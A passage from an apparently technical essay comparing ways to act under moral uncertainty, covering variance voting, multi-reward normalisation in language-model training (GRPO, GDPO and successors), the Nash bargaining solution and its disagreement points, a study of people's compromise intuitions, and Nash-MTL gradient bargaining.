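A third value changes this, because if C is worth 0, the gap between A and B is two fifths of the gap between A and C on any scale. Variance voting measures stakes through such comparisons, either with other options or with other states. Its sensitivity to stakes and its violation of Arrow's condition both come from these comparisons, so no adjustment to the spread can remove the violation and keep the sensitivity.

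The doomsday failure is different, because a rule can avoid it and still satisfy Pareto. Suppose the designer draws up a fixed list of possible options, weights them, and calculates each theory's spread over the whole list, including unavailable options. Adding a button to the room then changes neither the spreads nor the agent's choice among the old options. The rule is still unaffected by scale and is not a dictatorship. It violates Arrow's condition, since the value a theory assigns to an unavailable option affects the spread, but it satisfies the IIA that Ecoffet and Lehman tested. Arrow's and Sen's results rule out such consistency only for methods that use no information beyond the available options.

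This is the broad form of variance normalisation from moral philosophy, and it has the same weakness, since someone has to write the list. The agent needs a credence of about 0.78 to save ten people if the list contains doomsday, and 0.37 if the list doesn't. The agent would be consistent in either case. Keeping the spreads learned before the button was added has the same effect as leaving doomsday off the list.

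### One action among thousands

A fixed list does not prevent a theory with very narrow interests from gaining too much influence. Suppose a theory values one action at 1 and the other $k-1$ actions at 0. Its mean is $1/k$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{k-1}/k$, so after normalisation the gap between its favourite and everything else is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k-1}}$$

This is 2 for two actions, 2.3 for four and about 100 for ten thousand. For large $k$ it is roughly $\sqrt k$, so a theory that scores one action differently from all the others gains influence over whether that action is chosen as the number of alternatives grows.

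Suppose the agent has 1% credence in this theory and 99% in another that considers half the actions good and the other half equally bad. The second theory's normalised gap is 2. If the favoured action is one of the bad ones, it still wins once

$$0.01\times\frac{k}{\sqrt{k-1}}>0.99\times2$$

which happens at about 39,000 actions. If the second theory's values are instead evenly spaced from best to worst, and the favoured action is the worst, its gap is about 3.46 and the number rises to about 118,000. With 10% credence in the narrow theory, the corresponding numbers are only about 320 and 970.

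Ecoffet and Lehman's agents had four moves, far too few for this to matter. But a robot arm with seven joints and five settings per joint has 78,125 possible actions at every step. If each counts as an option, a theory with 1% credence could determine which action is taken, even if that action is bad according to the theories with the other 99%.

Such a theory could not always get a doomsday button pressed. If the majority theory rates the button as terrible and all other actions as equally good, its gap is also $k/\sqrt{k-1}$, and it wins because it has more credence. The risk comes from actions that the majority theory rates as bad but not exceptionally bad.

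Across-state normalisation creates a similar effect over time. Suppose every decision has two options, and a theory with 1% credence values them differently in only one decision in 10,000. Its normalised gap in that decision is 200. A theory with the other 99% credence and an equal gap in every decision has a normalised gap of 2. Weighted by credence, the 1% theory wins that decision by 2.00 to 1.98. The result seems fairer here, because the 1% theory has no influence on the other 9,999 decisions.

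### Normalising rewards for language models

In 2026 the same arithmetic became common in training language models on several rewards at once. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If there are several rewards, such as correctness and format, developers usually add them and then normalise the total.

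Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. They normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results, with a weight $w_k$ for each reward. The advantage of answer $j$ is

$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k^{(j)}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

GDPO's final step rescales the advantages over the whole training batch. If we treat the answers as options and the weights as credences, GDPO is variance voting with per-decision normalisation, except that it uses the totals to adjust the model's probabilities, much as the untested Variance-PG would, instead of picking the answer with the highest total.

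Liu and colleagues wanted to keep distinctions that GRPO loses, not to treat the rewards fairly. Suppose a model writes two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, and the first answer earns neither reward. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second answer earns one reward or both. When it earns both, GDPO doubles the advantages to −1.41 and 1.41, so the model learns more from an answer that is better in both respects.

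Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that was learning to call software tools. Averaged over five training runs, the results on a standard benchmark were:

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

This comparison does not show which property of GDPO helped. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so part of the gain may come from putting them on the same scale. The mathematics experiments do not have this problem, because both of their rewards, for correctness and for staying within a length limit, were 0 or 1. There GDPO raised one small model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 23.1% to 29.4%. For a larger model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two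 of the five mathematics benchmarks, despite Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" it. In another ablation, leaving out the final rescaling sometimes caused training to fail.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with weights are directly relevant to Proportional Say. Cutting the weight on the length reward to three quarters or a half hardly changed how often the model exceeded the length limit. The length reward was so much easier to earn that the model satisfied it first at either weight. So giving objectives equal or weighted influence on each update need not give them proportional influence on the final behaviour. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers, which is closer to ranking the objectives than to weighting them. On the AIME, the larger model's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of its answers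 that were too long also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### When a reward hardly varies

Both GDPO and variance voting inflate a reward that is nearly constant. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which half are correct and all but one have the right format. The badly formatted answer is one of the correct ones. For format, this is the theory with one special action again, only here the special action is the worst, and its gap is $16/\sqrt{15}\approx4.1$. The gap for correctness is 2. With equal weights, the advantages before the final rescaling are:

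| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 1 | 0.26 | 1.26 |
| Wrong, right format | −1 | 0.26 | −0.74 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | −3.87 | −2.87 |

Training discourages the correct answer almost four times as strongly as a wrong one, because of a format error that the model has nearly stopped making.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on a small constant in the denominator to stabilise such a reward. This works if all 16 answers have the right format, because the numerators are then zero. If one answer has the wrong format, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the constant makes almost no difference. Averaging the variance over many prompts would make this worse. If only one group in ten contained a format error, the gap for that error would rise from 4.1 to about 13.

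The small differences may also be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, in training on a single reward, dividing by the spread raises the minimum error of the estimated update as the reward's variance falls. Variance voting has a related problem with learned Q-values. A theory that is indifferent everywhere should have almost no influence on the vote, but the constant $\varepsilon$, one millionth, ensures this only if the errors in the theory's Q-values are well below 0.001. If the network's estimates vary by 0.01 between actions, normalisation turns these errors into votes of nearly full strength. Because variance voting normalises across states, this problem is limited to theories that are close to indifferent in every state, whereas in GDPO it can arise in any group.

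One proposed correction is to give a reward less weight as the model gets better at earning it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the average reward's position between its lowest and highest possible values, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\gamma=1$ and the averages from the example, this multiplies the correctness weight by 1/2 and the format weight by 1/16. The correct but badly formatted answer then scores +0.26, and a wrong answer in the right format scores −0.48. They report better results than GDPO on the harder correctness objective in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, with one training run for each configuration. The method needs a highest and lowest possible value for each reward, but many moral theories have no such bounds. Low achievement under a theory also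 need not mean that the theory should have more influence.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, instead give more weight to rewards that vary more. They multiply each normalised reward by its standard deviation, which cancels the division:

$$A_j=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\bigl(r_k^{(j)}-\mu_k\bigr)}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer in the group, so each reward's influence again depends on its original units. A nearly constant reward no longer dominates, but measuring a reward in units a tenth the size gives it ten times the influence. This is acceptable in Jiang and colleagues' setting, where every reward lies between 0 and 1. For moral theories, it would bring back the problem that variance voting was designed to solve. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also changes only the common divisor and leaves the rewards' relative sizes unchanged.

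Jiang and colleagues report average accuracy on mathematics of 42.2% for their method and 13.4% for GDPO, which is worse than the 25.8% the model scored before training. This is weak evidence against separate normalisation, because separate normalisation without GDPO's final rescaling scored 38.8% in their tests. GDPO's low score therefore seems to come from the rescaling or its implementation, even though Liu and colleagues found that the rescaling made training more stable.

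Other experiments suggest that normalisation solves the problem of scale but leaves conflicts between rewards. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on two rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. One measures how many of the model's attempts agree, and the other measures how confident the model is. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates. Normalising the rewards separately removed this imbalance, but the model still degenerated after about 240 steps unless they restrained the updates in another way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records four failed attempts to improve on a simpler baseline with variants of GDPO, and recommends rewarding secondary objectives only when the answer is correct. At least one of the four runs had an implementation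 fault, so they are not a clean test.

The sum itself can be the weak point. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, trained models to improve some properties of a drug molecule while preserving others. Before reinforcement learning, their model succeeded on 33.7% of tasks. GDPO with an ordinary sum reduced this to 9.5%, apparently because the model pursued the easy properties and sacrificed the rest. They then replaced the sum with

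$$A_j=-\log\sum_k e^{-A_{k,j}}$$

where $A_{k,j}$ is the normalised score of answer $j$ on property $k$. This formula gives most weight to the property on which the answer does worst, and success rose to 37.3%. Rescaling the raw property scores as well brought it to 47.0%.

A similar change to variance voting would favour actions that are not very bad under any theory. It could also choose compromises that a weighted sum never selects, such as switching the trolley when $X$ is 2.2. However, Gao and colleagues' formula has no credences, and a second copy of a theory would add a second term. Multiplying each exponential by the theory's credence would fix both problems, since two copies with credence 0.2 each would contribute the same as one with credence 0.4. Nobody appears to have tested that version on moral theories.

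## The Nash bargaining solution, and how it differs from Nash voting

Nash voting is named after the equilibrium that John Nash defined in 1951. The Nash bargaining solution, which he published a year earlier in *The Bargaining Problem*, answers a different question, namely what players should agree on if they can make a binding deal. It depends only on what each player would get from every possible deal and what each would get without one. Unlike Nash voting, it involves no votes, budgets or tactics.

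Nash voting and the Nash bargaining solution can choose different actions. In the earlier example, one theory values actions A, B and C at 0, 99 and 100, and the other values them at 100, 99 and 0. In a single decision, Nash voting never picks B, but the bargaining solution picks it at any credence between 0.01 and 0.99 because it assumes that neither theory can impose its favourite.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out what this solution would mean for moral uncertainty, with theories as the parties. The agent chooses the option $x$ with the largest product

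$$\prod_i\bigl(W_i(x)-d_i\bigr)^{C_i}$$

Here $x$ can be a single option or a lottery over several. If it is a lottery, $W_i(x)$ is its expected value under theory $i$. The number $d_i$ is the disagreement point's value under theory $i$. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point under every theory.

Units and zero points cancel. Suppose the designer multiplies all of theory $i$'s values by $\alpha$ and adds $\beta$. The gain becomes

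$$(\alpha W_i(x)+\beta)-(\alpha d_i+\beta)=\alpha\,(W_i(x)-d_i)$$

and the whole product grows by the factor $\alpha^{C_i}$. That factor is the same for every option, so the choice does not change.

Maximising the product is the same as maximising its logarithm, $\sum_i C_i\log(W_i(x)-d_i)$. Near the solution, a small change in theory $i$'s value has weight $C_i/(W_i(x)-d_i)$. Bargaining thus divides a theory's credence by its gain over $d_i$, rather than by its spread as variance voting does.

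### Choosing a disagreement point

In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point might be a strike. Moral theories do not really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates:

- the worst value available under each theory, even if no single option is the worst under all of them
- the same, but counting only options on the Pareto frontier
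- the random dictator lottery
- a fixed reference, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best apart from morality

The choice matters a great deal. In one of their examples, Abdullah has to fund one of four applications and divides his credence between two forms of utilitarianism:

| | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
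| Eradicating a disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not calculate what Abdullah should fund, but with equal credences the formula gives:

| Disagreement point | Its values | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of all four | −50, 0 | Cash transfers |
| Worst on the Pareto frontier | 10, 0 | Disease eradication |
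| Random dictator | 15, 5 | Disease eradication with probability 7/9, otherwise leaflets |
| Funding nothing, if worth 0 to both | 0, 0 | Disease eradication |

Neither theory recommends funding the rat experiment, but including it as an option changes the result in the first row. With a disagreement value of −50, the all-species theory gains 60 from the cash transfers. Moving to disease eradication would increase that gain by only a twelfth and reduce the other theory's gain by a tenth.

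If the disagreement point stays fixed, the solution satisfies IIA, because removing options that did not win leaves the winner with the largest product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't think IIA is compulsory in general, but they find it compelling that adding an option like the rat experiment, which every theory ranks below the same alternative, should make no difference. This is a reason to count only options on the Pareto frontier.

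Variance normalisation can use the same remedy, so they consider the two approaches about equal on this point. As in the doomsday problem, though, the remedy fails if any theory favours the unwanted option, even one with a tiny credence.

### With two options, random dictator returns

Suppose theory 1 prefers option $a_1$, theory 2 prefers $a_2$, and the disagreement point is the worst value under each. If the agent takes $a_1$ with probability $\lambda$, theory 1 gains $\lambda\Delta_1$ and theory 2 gains $(1-\lambda)\Delta_2$, where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the gaps between the options under each theory. The logarithm of the product is

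$$C_1\log\lambda+C_2\log(1-\lambda)+\text{a constant}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $C_1/\lambda=C_2/(1-\lambda)$, and since the credences sum to 1, $\lambda=C_1$. So the agent takes $a_1$ with probability equal to its credence in theory 1, as it would under random dictator.

The gaps no longer appear in the solution, so the stakes don't affect it. Greaves's slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably recommend refraining. Under the bargaining solution, they eat meat with 90% probability. Greaves uses random dictator as the disagreement point, but with two options the result is the same, because no other lottery is better under both theories.

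If a theory values every option equally, its gain is always zero, so the product is zero for every option and the rule can't rank them. Greaves lists this as an open problem, since even a tiny credence in such a theory is enough to cause it. In the classic trolley problem, utilitarianism is indifferent in this way when there is one person on each track ($X = 1$). The designer could leave the indifferent theory out of the product, and deontology alone would then determine the choice. But if $X$ were 1.001, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism would switch 60% of the time.

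Using the worst values as the disagreement point also brings back the doomsday button problem. Suppose the agent has 99.9% credence in a theory that values some useful action at 100, doing nothing at 0 and the button at −10,000, and 0.1% credence in a theory that values the button most and the other two options equally. The agent then presses the button with a probability of 0.1%, as it would under random dictator.

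Taking "do nothing" as the disagreement point reduces the chance of pressing the button to about one in 100,000 per decision, because the majority theory can now gain only 100 from a deal, and even a small chance of pressing the button cancels much of that gain. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would still have a 50% chance of pressing it within two hours.

### A third option

The bargaining solution differs from random dictator when a good compromise is available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with a disagreement point of (0, 0) and three options with values (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), where the first number is the value under theory 1. When the credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, the bargaining solution picks the middle option over both other options and every lottery.

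To see where those limits come from, move a little probability from the middle option to (1, 0). Theory 1 gains at a rate of 0.3 and theory 2 loses at a rate of 0.7. Each theory has a gain of 0.7 to start with, so the move raises the product only if

$$C_1\,\frac{0.3}{0.7}>(1-C_1)\,\frac{0.7}{0.7}\quad\text{or}\quad C_1>0.7$$

The lower limit follows by symmetry. Above 0.7, the agent moves away from the compromise gradually. At a credence of 0.8, it takes the middle option two thirds of the time and theory 1's favourite the other third, whereas MEC on the same numbers would take theory 1's favourite every time.

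In the double trolley problem with ten people on the main track, the worst values are −10 under utilitarianism and −4 under deontology. The gains are then:

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 9 | 0 |
| Switch | 8 | 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 4 |

Moving probability from switching to pushing raises the product only if $C_u/8>1-C_u$, which means $C_u$ is above 8/9. Moving probability from switching to doing nothing raises the product only if $(1-C_u)/3>C_u$, which means $C_u$ is below 0.25. The agent therefore always switches when its credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and about 0.89. The range for variance voting with per-decision normalisation is close to this, at 0.23 to 0.88.

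Between these same limits, switching is also better than random dictator under both theories. This is because, with two theories and three options, where each theory's best option is the other's worst, the compromise wins outright exactly when it is at least as good as random dictator under both.

Outside the range, the agent chooses between actions at random. At a credence of 0.1 in utilitarianism, it switches 40% of the time and does nothing the other 60%. At a credence of 0.95, it pushes the large man 55% of the time and switches the other 45%.

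A designer who dislikes lotteries can't simply forbid them. When the options are pushing, switching and doing nothing, pushing gives deontology a gain of zero and doing nothing gives utilitarianism a gain of zero, so both have a product of zero. Without lotteries, switching would therefore win even at a credence of 0.999 in one of the theories. In the classic trolley problem, both options would have a product of zero, so the rule could not choose between them.

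### Two choices or one

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two unrelated decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people nearby. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism treats the decision about killing as minor and the decision about the donation as major, while common-sense morality does the reverse.

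| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

The first number in each cell is the value under utilitarianism and the second the value under common-sense morality.

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, each has two options, so she flips a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one decision with four options, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both. She would make this choice at any credence in utilitarianism between 0.05 and 0.95 if the disagreement point is set to the worst values on the frontier.

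Nash voting has a similar weakness, since its result depends on how many decisions share a budget. If Jenny has a credence of 0.51 in utilitarianism and each decision has a new budget, utilitarianism wins both, so she kills one person and donates to reduce extinction risk. If the credences are equal and both decisions share one budget, each theory can put all its votes on the issue that matters most to it, which produces the same compromise as bargaining. This compromise is less secure than in bargaining, because with unequal credences the vote becomes a Colonel Blotto game and the compromise is no longer certain.

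In both cases someone has to choose which decisions to consider together, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. In principle Jenny should consider every decision of her life at once, but nobody can do that, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. They think MEC has no comparable problem as long as the theories treat the issues as separable, because the total for a combination is then the sum of its parts.

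That is true with a fixed exchange rate, but not with per-decision normalisation. At a credence of 0.51 in utilitarianism, Jenny would again kill one person and donate to reduce extinction risk if she normalised each decision separately, but would choose the compromise if she normalised them together. Variance voting with fixed spreads avoids this discrepancy.

Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, state the problem in general terms using a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the theories and the agent satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the agent never goes against a preference that all the theories share, the agent must maximise some weighted sum of the theories' values. The bargaining solution maximises such a sum in any single decision, but the weights can change from one decision to the next.

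In Hänni and Popper's example, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the credences are equal. The first decision is between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second is between (2, 0) and (0, 1). The agent flips a coin both times. The first coin flip is best only if the two theories have equal weights, and the second only if theory 2 has twice the weight of theory 1. They conclude that Nash bargaining is not a rational procedure for more than one decision.

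If the values of the two decisions can be added, the two coin flips have a total expected value of 1.5 under theory 1 and 1 under theory 2. The agent could instead take (0, 1) in the first decision and (2, 0) in the second, for a total of 2 and 1, which is better under theory 1 and no worse under theory 2. Bargaining over both decisions together would select these two options.

### Splitting the money or tossing a coin

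The bargaining solution ranks options that are moderately good under every theory above options that are very good under one, because the logarithm flattens out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this moral risk aversion. Their example has two equally likely states of the world and two theories with equal credence. Option $a$ is worth 2 under theory 1 and 1 under theory 2 in the first state, and the reverse in the second. Option $b$ is worth 2 under theory 1 and 1 under theory 2 in both states.

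MEC is indifferent, since both options have an overall average of 1.5. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product is 1.5 for $a$ and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for $b$, so bargaining prefers $a$. (The draft prints 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these products.)

The bargaining solution looks attractive for charity. James is unsure whether money does more good against poverty or for animals, and many people in his position want to divide their donation. If value is linear in money under both theories, then under MEC he should give everything to one cause, unless the causes tie. The bargaining solution, with the worst values as the disagreement point, divides the money in proportion to his credences. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) discusses a bargaining view in which each theory's representative starts with a share of the agent's resources proportional to the agent's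 credence in that theory.

But the bargaining solution ranks splitting the money equally with James giving it all to one cause, chosen by a lottery whose odds match the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept this. Those people want safety in the actual outcome, while the formula protects only each theory's expected value.

According to the slides, people are also inclined to hedge when they are uncertain about facts, such as which charity is better run, and bargaining between theories doesn't help them with that uncertainty. If giving has diminishing returns, MEC recommends splitting donations under both moral and factual uncertainty.

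The preference for lotteries also violates independence, an axiom of expected utility. At equal credences, James is indifferent between the two causes but strictly prefers a coin toss between them to either one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from MEC must violate some axiom of expected utility.

### How far it resists fanaticism

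Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but about $10^{19}$ of them are alive at any time. Under MEC, even a very small credence that they matter can lead her to devote almost all her time and money to reducing their suffering. Under Nash bargaining with two options and the worst values as the disagreement point, she would do so with a probability equal to that credence, however many insects there are.

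This protection covers uncertainty between theories, but whether insects are sentient may be a question of fact. If so, a single theory that counts all suffering would already include the tiny probability of insect sentience in its expected values. Bargaining takes those values as given, so the theory could still be fanatical on its own.

The protection also depends on the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that with two options, the agent takes $a_2$, the favourite of theory 2, for certain when

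$$\frac{C_2}{C_1}>\frac{W_1(a_1)-W_1(a_2)}{W_1(a_2)-d_1}\cdot\frac{W_2(a_2)-d_2}{W_2(a_2)-W_2(a_1)}$$

Suppose the agent has 99% credence in theory 1 and 1% in theory 2. Theory 1 values $a_1$ at 1 and $a_2$ at 0, theory 2 values them the other way round, and $d_2$ is 0. If $d_1$ is also 0, the agent takes $a_2$ with a probability of 1%. If $d_1$ is below −99, it always takes $a_2$. Theory 1 then has a very weak bargaining position, because a breakdown would be a disaster by its standards and any deal would avoid most of the loss. A designer who chose a dangerous default as the disagreement point could therefore let a theory that the agent hardly believes determine what the agent does.

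In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC. They objected mainly to its moral risk aversion and the problem of small worlds, and thought its best defence was its resistance to fanaticism. They also preferred MEC in the abstract of a 2023 working paper. In the version of the article published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they called it "an open question" whether bargaining is better than MEC with a structural way of comparing theories, such as variance normalisation.

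### Do people prefer the product or the sum?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule better matches people's judgements. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department was considering three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. Participants picked the proposal they considered the "best compromise".

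One proposal, for example, would save the three groups \$1, \$101 and \$101 per medical visit, while another would save each group \$51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

In the main experiment, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The researchers used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagree and 11 in which they agree. Some participants also saw a chart in which the area of each proposal corresponded to the sum. Others saw one in which its volume corresponded to the product, and some saw both. Each condition had 102 participants.

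| Charts | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the shared option when the rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Guessing would give 33%. People preferred the product to the sum even with the area chart, which should have made the sum more appealing. They also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality and to a rule that maximises the benefit of the worst-off group. The last row is harder to interpret, because people without charts often missed the option that was best under both rules.

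Moore and colleagues tested the product with only one disagreement point. They multiplied the raw benefits, which amounts to a disagreement value of zero for each group. If a breakdown would instead raise the cost of a visit by \$100 for everyone, the gains in the example would be 101, 201 and 201 under one proposal and 151 for each group under the other. The proposal with the larger sum would then also have the larger product.

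It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to moral theories, because the groups consisted of people, who can be treated unfairly, and each scenario measured every group's benefit in the same unit. The choice of rule may matter less often than the experiment suggests. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing data sets, they disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, 3 of 291 and 89 of 12,600.

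### Bargaining over how to train a network

In machine learning, the best-known use of the bargaining solution is Nash-MTL, a 2022 method for training one network on several tasks. At each training step, the tasks bargain over how to change the network's parameters. A task's gain is the rate at which a change improves its performance, and the disagreement point is to leave the network as it is. If $g_i$ is the gradient of task $i$'s performance, the method looks for the step $v$ of a fixed length that maximises

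$$\sum_i\log(g_i\cdot v)$$

Suppose two tasks have gradients at right angles, one ten times as long as the other. Adding the gradients would produce a step almost entirely in the direction of the longer one. Nash-MTL moves equally far in both directions, and multiplying one task's scores by another factor of ten would make no difference. But the formula has no credences, so duplicating a task would add a second term and give that task more influence.

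Nash-MTL has a natural disagreement point, which is to leave the network unchanged, whereas moral theories have no natural disagreement point. But Nash-MTL solves a new bargaining problem at every step, so the problem of small worlds applies here too. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) places Nash-MTL in a general family of methods and gives conditions under which such methods approach a point where no small change would improve every objective. There can be many such points, and some may be much better than others for a particular objective.

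*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) used Nash-MTL and eight other methods to train language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly, and measured all three objectives on MATH-500, a standard test. On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, Nash-MTL made the answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. Seven of the other methods did the same, and the eighth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives, while a simple weighted sum still reduced accuracy.

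An exact Nash-MTL step improves every objective at least slightly, so the lost accuracy on the first model must come from something the formula leaves out, such as noise in the gradient estimates or the finite size of real training steps. Lu and Jiang trace such losses partly to easy objectives dominating the combined score. They propose raising an objective's weight whenever its reward stops rising and falling with that score. With this method, accuracy on the first model fell 10.1 percentage points from its peak, compared with 14.9 for the weighted sum.

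Ecoffet and Lehman did not test bargaining, but a morally uncertain agent could use it to choose a whole policy instead of single actions. If $V_i(\pi)$ is the expected total choice-worthiness of policy $\pi$ under theory $i$, the agent would maximise $\sum_i C_i\log(V_i(\pi)-d_i)$, whose gradient is

$$\sum_i\frac{C_i}{V_i(\pi)-d_i}\,\nabla V_i(\pi)$$

Training would then resemble MEC with weights that change as the policy improves. In the guard trolley problem, the agent would choose randomly between complete plans, so it would never lie to the guard and then fail to push. The designer would still have to choose the disagreement point and where an episode ends.
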